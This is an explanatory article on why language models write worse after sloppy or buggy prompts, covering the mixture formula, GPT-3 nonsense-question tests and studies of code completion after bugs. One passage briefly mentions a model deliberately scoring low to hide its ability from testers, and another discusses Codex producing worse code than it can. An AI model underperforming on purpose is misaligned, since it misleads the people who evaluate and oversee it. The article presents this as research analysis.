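# How language models match the quality of the text they are given

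## Why a text predictor responds to the quality of its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To build a chatbot or coding assistant, companies first train such a network to predict vast amounts of human writing, from encyclopedias to forum arguments, and then usually train it further to answer people helpfully. The writing in the first stage ranges from expert to hopeless. Careless text is usually followed by more careless text, so a network that has learned to predict it tends to continue it in the same way. A prompt with mistakes may therefore lead a model to produce worse work than it could from a clean one.

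The effect of prompt quality matters to anyone who writes prompts, and even more to anyone who tests models, because a low score may reflect the prompt rather than the model. But it is easy to blame this effect too often. Models also do badly when a prompt is unlike anything in their training, when they copy specific mistakes from the prompt, and when the task is too hard for them. Telling these causes apart requires a little theory.

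### Prediction and the unseen author

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In training, the model receives the beginning of a document and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats across the whole collection of documents. To generate text, a program picks a token using the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The text the model receives at each step is the context, and the text it adds is the continuation. Each new token joins the context, so later predictions depend partly on the model's own earlier output.

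This kind of training favours accurate prediction of what people wrote, whether or not they wrote it well. A model that put all its probability on the correct answer to every arithmetic question would predict internet text less accurately than one that left some probability for common mistakes.

To predict text well, a model needs to estimate things the text never states, such as whether it is a news report or a parody, who wrote it, and how skilled the writer is. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, and it is presumably false, but a plausible continuation still requires some estimate of what else a person who believed it would believe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains more generally that a speaker's traits, values and style persist, so inferring them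 can make the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. Skill also persists, so a programmer who has made two elementary errors in forty lines will probably make more.

### The mixture formula and a worked example

Let q stand for the quality of the author, meaning how skilled or careful the author is. The probability of a particular continuation is then

p(next | context) = Σ_q p(next | q, context) · p(q | context)

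The left side is the probability of some next token, line or chess move, given the text so far. The right side sums over the possible levels of quality. For each level, the first factor is the probability that an author of that level would continue this way, given the text so far. The second factor is the probability that the author of this context has that level. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, makes this second factor, p(q | context), proportional to p(q), how common such authors are, times p(context | q), how likely such an author would be to produce this text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with a different hidden variable, a "concept" that governs how a document proceeds.

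An invented example shows how fast the second factor can change. Suppose 80% of the players in a collection of chess games are strong and 20% are weak. In a certain kind of position, a strong player finds the good move 90% of the time and makes a particular blunder 1% of the time. A weak player finds the good move 40% of the time and makes that blunder 20% of the time. Before any evidence about the player, the predicted chance of a good move is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%.

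Now suppose the player blunders. The weak-player explanation has weight 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 and the strong-player explanation has weight 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the chance that the player is weak rises from 20% to about 83%. The predicted chance of a good next move falls to about 48%. After a second blunder, the chance that the player is weak is about 99%, and the predicted chance of a good move falls to about 40.5%. The model's knowledge of chess stays the same throughout, and only its estimate of whose moves it is predicting changes.

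However many blunders follow, the predicted chance of a good move never drops below 40%, the rate at which weak players make good moves, so some other explanation is needed if a model does worse than the worst authors in its training data. Good moves reverse the decline, but slowly. A blunder is 20 times as likely from a weak player, while a good move is only 2.25 times as likely from a strong one, so it takes four good moves to outweigh one blunder. Outside information about the author can also weaken the effect. If a header on the game made it 99% certain at the start that the player was strong, one blunder would raise the chance that the player was weak to only 17%, and the predicted chance of a good move would still be about 82%.

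The example makes two simplifications that matter for real tests. It treats blunders as independent evidence, whereas real mistakes come in clusters. For this reason, *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which models how belief about hidden structure shifts as a context grows, lets evidence build up more slowly than the length of the text. The example also leaves out how a program chooses a move from the probabilities. If weak players' errors are spread over many moves, a good move with a probability of 40% may still be the most probable one. A program that always picks the most probable move would then show no decline in its play, while one that draws moves in proportion to their probability would show the full decline.

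### What the evidence for this account covers

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any collection of text, however one sorts the authors. A perfect predictor of that text would satisfy it. It is an empirical question whether an actual network estimates anything like q and then uses the estimate.

Xie and colleagues set out to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. After lines stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, OpenAI's GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account the examples reveal a hidden concept, such as the usual course of a Wikipedia biography from name to nationality to occupation. They proved that a model which has fitted its training data exactly will make the best possible predictions as the examples accumulate,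 on one main condition: each example must carry more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. (In ordinary text, "German" rarely leads straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from a single concept, extra examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the training text consisted of random transitions, and when the prompt drew on concepts absent from the training text. These controls are the most persuasive part of the work because they tie the ability to a mixture in the training data. The hidden variable in these experiments was the kind of document, not the writer's skill. The mathematics would also allow q to be skill, but the experiments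 give no evidence that large models trained on real text keep track of it.

Andreas studied authors more directly. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of contributor. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 ten-sentence articles without labels showing which type wrote each one. A linear probe could still recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. (A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal activations.) When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network both represented the author's type and wrote accordingly, as the formula requires.

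For evidence from real text, Andreas cited experiments by other researchers. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted the reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. Stephanie Lin and colleagues had tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than small ones, as one might expect if better predictors also predict popular errors better. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, while one filled with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to below 20%.

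The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant of these. The example questions in the prompts were unrelated to the test questions, so the models could not have copied their wrong answers from the prompt. But the prompts varied the author's apparent honesty and aims at least as much as the author's competence, and even with the best prompt, 42% of the answers were untruthful. Andreas himself describes the representations found in all these studies as narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

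Later work has tried to extend the account to full-sized models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and direct edits to a model's activations as two ways of shifting its belief in hidden concepts. But there is good evidence that real models are not exact Bayesian reasoners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) compared two ways of predicting the next item in a series whose order carries no information. In the first, the model predicted the item directly. In the second, it generated several further items before predicting, and the results were averaged over many runs. A Bayesian predictor must give the same answer both ways, because the generated items add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this test in some settings, with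 predictions that drifted as the generated series grew longer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on a context.

*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity from accumulating evidence, but this improvement did not reliably carry over to their predictions of what would happen next. A model can apparently estimate the formula's p(q | context) well and still use that estimate poorly. So even if a probe can read an author's skill from a model's activations, that doesn't prove the estimate affects what the model writes. To find out, researchers have to alter the estimate and check whether the output changes.

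So the percentages in the chess example indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. A model can deviate a lot from Bayes' rule and still write worse after bad text than after good text.

### Unfamiliar input and copying

According to the quality inference explanation, a model writes badly because it estimates that its text has an unskilled writer. There are two main competing explanations.

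The first is unfamiliar input, where the context is unlike the training data and the model cannot process it well. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers, where a fixed rule determines the answer, so probability should not matter. Accuracy still varied substantially with how probable the task and the example were. Text in cipher is rare, but that does not imply its author is careless or incompetent.

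The model also copies particular errors in the context, whatever it infers about their author. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes part of the mechanism, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it then. These components can work even on sequences unlike the training data. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with wrong answers and read off the models' predictions at successive layers of the network. In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions. Past a critical layer the predictions diverged, and accuracy after incorrect examples fell progressively. Certain components in the late layers attended to the false answers and copied them, and disabling those components reduced the loss of accuracy.

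Assistants from the last two years also readily copy the text they are given. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and the models often repeated the wrong answer they had seen.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what a change to the prompt will do:

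| Change to the prompt | Quality inference | Unfamiliar input | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add mistakes typical of weak authors | Worse work generally, including new mistakes | Little harm, since such text is common | The same mistakes come back |
| Make the text strange but expert | Little harm | Worse work | Little harm |
| Add a credible statement that the author is an expert | Partial recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
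| Move to a step where the earlier mistakes cannot recur | Work still suffers | Work suffers only if the text is odd | Recovery |

Some popular evidence does not distinguish copying from an inference about the author's competence. Nam and colleagues found that performance dropped by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Copying would produce this drop, but so would a growing estimate that the author is incompetent. They also found that a *correct* solution in the context narrowed the range of solutions that models went on to produce, which copying explains easily and an inference about poor quality does not.

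A copied mistake can also be hard to recognise, because the model may copy its meaning rather than its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found one set of components that copies individual tokens and another that copies whole words by meaning. When they disabled the token-copying set, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

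Random mistakes in a prompt lower the quality it implies, but they also make it less familiar to the model, because human beginners don't make mistakes like these. A test that uses random mistakes can't show which of the two changes caused a drop in performance unless it varies them separately. More than one explanation may hold at once, so it is useful to measure how much of the drop each accounts for.

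### Capability and the score under one prompt

A model's underlying capability is the best performance that its existing knowledge and skills support under suitable conditions, and its score under any one prompt can be lower. In the chess example, the model can predict strong players, who find good moves 90% of the time, but a tester who gave it a game with two blunders would see good moves only about 40% of the time. Even the prompt with no blunders gives only 80%, because the prediction still averages over both kinds of player. A real lack of ability would appear in the formula's first factor. If the network cannot work out what a strong player would do, evidence that the player is strong will not help.

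Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the same point about programming in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that models trained only on prediction can write high-quality code but often do not, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. They also compare a model's error to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have meant the character to be wrong or may not know the correct temperature, and the sentence would be the same in both cases.

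Elicitation is the search for a prompt, examples or light training that will bring out a capability the model already has. Training can also teach new capabilities, so a model that improves after extra training may or may not have had the skill before. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in later training, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. A model that deliberately hides its ability from testers is a different case, because it scores low on purpose and not because of its estimate of the author.

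The formula most directly describes a base model, which has had only the prediction training. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users helpfully. In the formula's terms, that training resembles a strong prior in favour of one competent author, the assistant, however badly the user writes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that the further training removes a base model's flexibility to take on whatever personality fits the context. If so, a user's sloppy spelling should lower the quality of a chat model's output less than a base model's.

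Some harm may remain, because much of the base model survives in the chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in the activations of the open model OLMo-3 that correspond to character traits. These directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the prediction training and remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model. Marks and colleagues asked the chat model Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that normally marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as though the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file.

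A reasoning model is a chat model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the context, so the model can notice and correct a mistake, but it also continues from any mistake it leaves uncorrected.

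## Nonsense questions put to GPT-3

In mid-2020 OpenAI gave a limited group of people access to its base model GPT-3. Some of them tested how much it understood by asking it questions with no sensible answer, and it usually answered them anyway.

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering. It contained five factual questions, each followed by a correct one-sentence answer. Question lines started with "Q:" and answer lines with "A:". One question was who won the 1995 World Series, and the answer given was the Atlanta Braves. Lacker added his own questions below these and let GPT-3 write the answers.

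GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, such as how many eyes a giraffe has. But it also answered that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked "How do you sporgle a morgle?", GPT-3 wrote "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." When he asked whether it understood these questions, it wrote that it did. Lacker found GPT-3 impressive in some areas and "clearly subhuman" in others, and warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically.

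In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short passages to continue. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell the mixture because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

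*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022) lists nine questions that Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 13, 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he argued, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He thought there were no concepts behind its fluent prose.

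### Why one confident answer leads to another

In Lacker's prompt, every question gets an answer, and nearly every answer repeats the words of the question. Quizzes and FAQ pages look like this, and they almost never include a reply that a question makes no sense. A model predicting the next line of such a document should assign a high probability to another confident answer.

So GPT-3 objects to a question only if it recognises the nonsense and predicts that the answerer in this document would point it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99% probability to a question being nonsense, but that answerers in this sort of document object to nonsense only 2% of the time. The chance of an objection is then about 2%. Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish this model from one that can't recognise nonsense. The mixture formula applies again, but here the hidden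 variable is the kind of document rather than the author's skill.

The first bad answer becomes part of the context, which makes another more likely. After GPT-3 had given the sun one eye, the document looked like the work of someone who was joking or bluffing, and GPT-3 gave a blade of grass one eye too. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, rictic's reply on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the same thing had happened with Hofstadter and Bender's questions, if they asked them all in one session. GPT-3 would also produce this pattern if it copied its earlier answers. When Lacker asked who would win the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, it named the New York Yankees each time. Neither effect explains the first bad answer in a session, though the question-and-answer format might.

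Marcus and Davis's passages resembled stories and contained no list of confident answers. When a storyteller mentions that you can't smell your drink, something is usually wrong with it. Marcus and Davis's full results, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, support this reading. The article's quotation stopped at "You are now dead", but GPT-3 had gone on to supply a moral, that if you are going to drink something you should make sure you know what it is.

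The story explanation doesn't fully excuse GPT-3's mistake, however. Marcus and Davis also tried the passage with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant in place of the grape juice. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable text, all three drinkers ended up in hospital, while the grape juice drinker died. The plot evidently affected the ending much more than the ingredient did. GPT-3 may have learned that grape juice is harmless, but this had no visible effect on the ending.

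The published failures also came from a selected set. Marcus and Davis first tried their passages on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it continued sensibly. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3 itself, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but they rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless" because of this selection. The tests show that GPT-3 could fail in every domain they tried, but not how often it would fail on passages not chosen for difficulty.

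### The "yo be real" prompt

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, answered Lacker on Twitter. As Arram Sabeti recounts in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Cammarata said that GPT-3 is "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do" rather than trying to be right, so the prompt has to describe what the AI can and cannot do. He added two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction about a conversation between a human and a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense.

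With this prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit. Sabeti found that "yo" had a probability of about 36% as the first word, and the runner-up, "A", had 17.5%. When he forced GPT-3 to start with "A", it confidently made up an answer, writing that a quoit has two bonks.

Cammarata told Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. So Sabeti wrote a longer prompt with 13 examples, five of them nonsense, and tried 51 more questions. He removed each question before asking the next, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. He also had GPT-3 always choose the most probable text.

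| Kind of question | Example | Correctly sorted as sensible or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible, about physical possibility | Can I jump to the moon? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

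GPT-3 missed only one nonsense question, which asked for the volume of a square, and answered it with a formula. That is a good result for a model said to have no concepts. But GPT-3 also rejected 7 of the 36 sensible questions, including one about the address of San Francisco City Hall. The perfect score in the first row came only after Sabeti changed his prompt. GPT-3 had at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that every example in the prompt beginning with "How" was nonsense. He added two sensible ones, which fixed the problem.

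His most revealing test used eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in the prompt. The prompt treated a question about rainbows and Hawaii as nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii. It also rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", which resembles the sporgling question, and two of three questions about learning the piano, because one of the examples was about where rocks learn to play it. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight questions in all, so it was partly matching words against the examples.

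### How much a hint can show

Cammarata's prompt also told GPT-3 that some of the questions would be nonsense, which makes nonsense much easier to spot. Another commenter on rictic's post illustrated this with rough numbers. A model might start by giving any question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense without a warning, and a 1 in 3 chance with one. To raise that chance to 80%, the model needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of about 40,000 without the warning, but only 8 with it. An odd combination of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", might supply a factor of 8 even if the model doesn't understand the question. A factor of 40,000 probably requires some knowledge of bridges and Egypt.

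This is a good reason not to treat the answers to the new prompt as proof of understanding. But it doesn't justify Hofstadter's inference, because the original format discouraged GPT-3 from objecting to any nonsense it recognised. The warning may have made GPT-3 both better at recognising nonsense and more likely to object to it, so neither test measures recognition alone.

In 2022 rictic tried a similar warning on Hofstadter and Bender's questions, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to ask a sensible question or a nonsensical one. In this single session, GPT-3 reliably told them apart. (The post also points out that a Sudanese refugee nearly walked across the Channel in 2015, through the tunnel, so Hofstadter and Bender's question about the record for walking across it wasn't pure nonsense.)

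Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating common questions from unusual ones. He wrote a prompt with three options: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" to some very easy questions, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance but not reliable, and noted that his sample was very small.

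Some of this unreliability came from how the testers sampled GPT-3's answers. One commenter found that GPT-3 dismissed a question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up as nonsense. Another reran that commenter's questions, generating 20 answers to each and keeping the one that GPT-3 rated most probable. This time GPT-3 answered that there was no record of the size of the house, a much better reply. But it began each of the last five answers with "There is no record of", so it may have been repeating a phrase that had worked. It also got worse on one question, replying "Yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

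OpenAI also kept changing the model, so a successful rerun in 2022 is weak evidence of what the 2020 model could do. The version that rictic used had been further trained to follow instructions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had once invented a different answer on each attempt, but by then it gave the same sensible answer every time. The post raises the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting individual answers.

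### Gwern's maxim and the critics' reply

The best-known defence of GPT-3 came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who tested it extensively in 2020. A heading in Gwern's *GPT-3* reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". If GPT-3 answers correctly under some prompt, it must contain the knowledge. If it fails, the cause may be a poorly written prompt, too few examples or bad settings. Gwern reported many such cases when he retried other people's failures. Lacker's post links to Gwern's demonstrations of GPT-3 expressing uncertainty and keeping track of a sequence of operations.

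A correct answer proves knowledge only if luck and the prompt can't explain it. Marcus and Davis got GPT-3 to call the grape juice mixture safe by offering it a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", but random guessing would be right half the time. To show knowledge, GPT-3 would also have to call bleach dangerous when given the same prompt.

Gwern doesn't apply the second half literally, which would mean that no number of failures could count against a model. After many users had tried and failed to make GPT-3 rhyme, he concluded that it could not really do so. He explained that GPT-3 receives text in chunks that hide the spelling and sound of words. Persistent failure under varied prompts, together with a reason to expect it, is decent evidence that an ability is missing.

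Marcus and Davis had anticipated the argument that better prompts would get better answers. They replied that nobody knows in advance which wording will produce the right answer, and asking is no use to someone who has to know the answer to choose the prompt.

A general warning partly answers this objection, because the user doesn't need to know which questions are nonsense. A developer can write it once and place it before every question. OpenAI apparently did something similar, since a commenter on rictic's post noticed that its standard question-and-answer prompt had begun to use "Unknown" as a reply. But the warning also led GPT-3 to reject some questions wrongly, and small changes in wording could still change the result. The claim that GPT-3 was unreliable is therefore much better supported than the claim that it had no concepts.

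### Later models

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, handled Hofstadter and Bender's questions without any warning about nonsense, according to commenters on rictic's post. Scott Alexander's *My Bet* had described a recurring pattern in which critics present a failure as proof that a model lacks real intelligence, and a bigger model soon gets the same task right. ChatGPT's success doesn't show that size was responsible, because OpenAI had also trained it to answer people helpfully, which makes it much more likely from the start to answer as someone who objects to nonsense.

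## Completing code that already contains bugs

Code is easier to mark than answers to nonsense questions, because a computer can run it against tests. OpenAI used such tests to check whether bad code in a prompt leads a model to write more bad code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Codex was not trained as an assistant, so it continued whatever code it received.

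The same paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a docstring describing what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its solution counts as correct if it passes every test. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

### The Codex experiment

The researchers took 30 of these problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each. Most of the buggy programs ran without an error message but gave wrong answers. One was supposed to put the letters of each word in alphabetical order, but a single wrong character made it sort the letters of the whole sentence.

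The researchers gave Codex three kinds of prompts. Some had three problems with correct solutions before the problem Codex had to solve, some had three with buggy solutions, and some had no examples. The examples never included the problem being tested. In some prompts, the researchers also added a comment just before the task, instructing Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

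Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped a little but left most of the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. (The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is hard to put an exact number on the gap.)

This is good evidence for quality inference. The buggy examples didn't make the new problem any harder, and Codex couldn't repeat a wrong line because the new problem needed a different function. It could still have copied a type of mistake, such as stopping a loop one step early. Counting the kinds of bug Codex went on to write would help show whether it did. Three neat functions with one subtle bug each may also have looked more like debugging exercises than a careless programmer's work. The mixture formula would predict more bugs whether the examples looked like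 exercises or careless work.

The growing gap is also consistent with quality inference, since a better predictor should pick up subtler evidence about the author. But the gap would probably grow even without quality inference, because a model that solves few problems can't lose many percentage points. If buggy examples cut every model's score by a quarter, a model that normally solves 4% of problems would lose one percentage point, and a model that solves 28% would lose seven.

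### Why OpenAI called this misalignment

Chen and colleagues described the result as misalignment rather than inability. They call a model misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of producing the preferred output and of telling which one the user wants. They use "capable" broadly, to include anything elicitation would bring out.

Codex clearly met the first condition, because it wrote better code after correct examples. The evidence for the second is weaker. The researchers told Codex to write correct code and assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise such an instruction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

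They also considered whether the buggy examples were unfamiliar enough to disrupt the model's performance. They thought this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, so the prompts should have looked like ordinary bad code. This is a reasonable reply, though correct examples written in a strange style would have tested it directly.

The instruction's small effect isn't surprising, because a model trained only to predict text uses a comment as more evidence about the file, not as an order. A comment that mentions bugs in the earlier code also confirms that they are there. Chen and colleagues similarly describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt, not to be helpful. They expected it to continue insecure code with more insecure code, and to add some flaws even after fairly good code.

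Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the largest model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%. This is consistent with ordinary Codex averaging over good and bad programmers, but the extra training also gave the model practice at this kind of problem, so it may have learned something new.

### When the bug is inside the solution

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a test that sounds similar but measures something quite different, because they put the bug in the program the model had to finish.

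The buggy-HumanEval dataset contains 1,896 unfinished programs based on 107 HumanEval problems. Each program started as a correct solution in which one operator was reversed, for example by changing a plus to a minus or "equal" to "not equal". Only changes that made the program fail a test were kept. The program was then cut off at some point after the change, and a model had to write the rest.

They scored the models by pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests. To estimate it, they generated 100 completions of each unfinished program and took the fraction that passed. They averaged these scores within each problem before averaging across problems, so that problems with many unfinished versions didn't count more.

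| Model | Clean partial code | Partial code with a reversed operator | No partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

Reversing one operator in the partial code cut the four smaller models' scores from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. They scored 3.9–9.3% with no partial code, which is better than they did with the buggy code. The 16-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

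These are huge drops, but most of the damage probably occurs because the bug makes the obvious next line wrong, not because of the model's estimate of the programmer. In one problem, the function should return "True" if a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct program adds each transaction to the balance and then checks whether the balance is less than zero. The buggy version checks whether it is zero or more, so the obvious next line, "return True", is wrong.

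The model can still finish the program correctly by writing "continue", which skips to the next transaction, and then "return True". But a good programmer would normally go back and fix the operator, which the models couldn't do because they could only add text at the end. Even a model that predicted how an expert would finish the program might therefore fail. In the Codex experiment, by contrast, the usual solution to the new problem was still correct.

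Dinh and colleagues looked at why the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model failed. In 90% of cases, its most common completion was the same with the bug as without it. They suggest the model ignores small changes and defaults to common patterns. In other cases it reacted to the bug but couldn't work around it, probably because good code rarely contains such workarounds.

The most informative check attached completions written after buggy code to the original, clean code. The 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for completions written after clean code. So nearly three quarters of the loss came from leaving the wrong operator in place, as was also roughly true for the smallest CodeGen model. Quality inference might explain part of the remaining 14 points, but some of the completions that still failed may have been sensible workarounds for the bug, which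 would break a program that doesn't have it.

Language models can often detect these bugs. Dinh and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each token in the program with the probability of the most likely token at that position. In one example, the reversed operator had a probability of 1% and the original had 95%. This method found the line containing the bug in about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval programs. The model's probabilities showed evidence of a mistake, but this usually had no visible effect on the most common completion. One odd operator in otherwise competent code may also be too little evidence to lower an estimate of the programmer's skill by much.

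The team's second dataset, buggy-FixEval, uses real mistakes from programming contests. It pairs the first half of a user's rejected program with the first half of the version the contest site later accepted. One rejected program, meant to form plurals, compared the last letter of the word with the whole word because its author had left out the quotation marks around "s". Scores fell from 24.1–37.8% with the accepted code to 1.2–4.3% with the rejected code.

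With these programs, attaching the completions to the clean code raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score only from 4.3% to 4.6%, so most of the completions failed even with correct code. Perhaps real mistakes, unlike a reversed operator, lead a model to predict code typical of a weak programmer. But the rejected and accepted programs could also differ in ways unrelated to the bug, so a good completion of one might fail when attached to the other. The result is compatible with quality inference but isn't strong evidence for it.

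### Lines that programmers once got wrong

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave a model only the code above the faulty line, so it didn't see the bug, and had it write what came next. They then compared the first line the model wrote with the original faulty line and with the corrected one.

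On average, each of the seven models wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the corrected version and 149 that matched or resembled the buggy version. Depending on the model, 26% to 61% of the lines resembled neither closely enough to count. The models did better on other lines from the same projects. GPT-4, for example, exactly reproduced 29.85% of those lines, but only 12.27% of the corrected versions of the faulty lines.

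The researchers couldn't run single lines, so they measured how similar each completion's text was to the faulty line and to its correction. These two can differ by a single character, so a completion that only roughly resembles both may end up in either group almost by chance. The 1:1 ratio therefore doesn't mean that half of the code these models write is wrong. Exact matches are more reliable. The seven models together reproduced the corrected line 495 times and the faulty line 415 times.

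Guo and colleagues interpret exact matches with faulty lines as memorised training data. Such matches made up 83% of GPT-4o's buggy lines but only 15% of Gemma 7B's. The paper's abstract gives an average of 44.44%, but the totals for the seven models work out at about 40%.

Some of these lines were surely memorised, but a model can also make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it. In one example, the code should have set the variable "iterator2" using the object "p2", but the original programmer used "p1", and so did GPT-3.5. This is an easy slip when writing two nearly identical lines in a row.

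The researchers also tested newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-4o reproduced the faulty line exactly in 6.16% of cases, down from 27.84% with the older bugs. But its correct and buggy lines were still about equally common, at 28.54% and 29.86%. Memorisation may therefore explain many of GPT-4o's exact copies, but it doesn't explain why buggy lines were about as common as correct ones. Gemma 7B reproduced slightly more of the newer bugs than of the older ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also had a nearly even split on the original set, with about 35% correct and 33% buggy.

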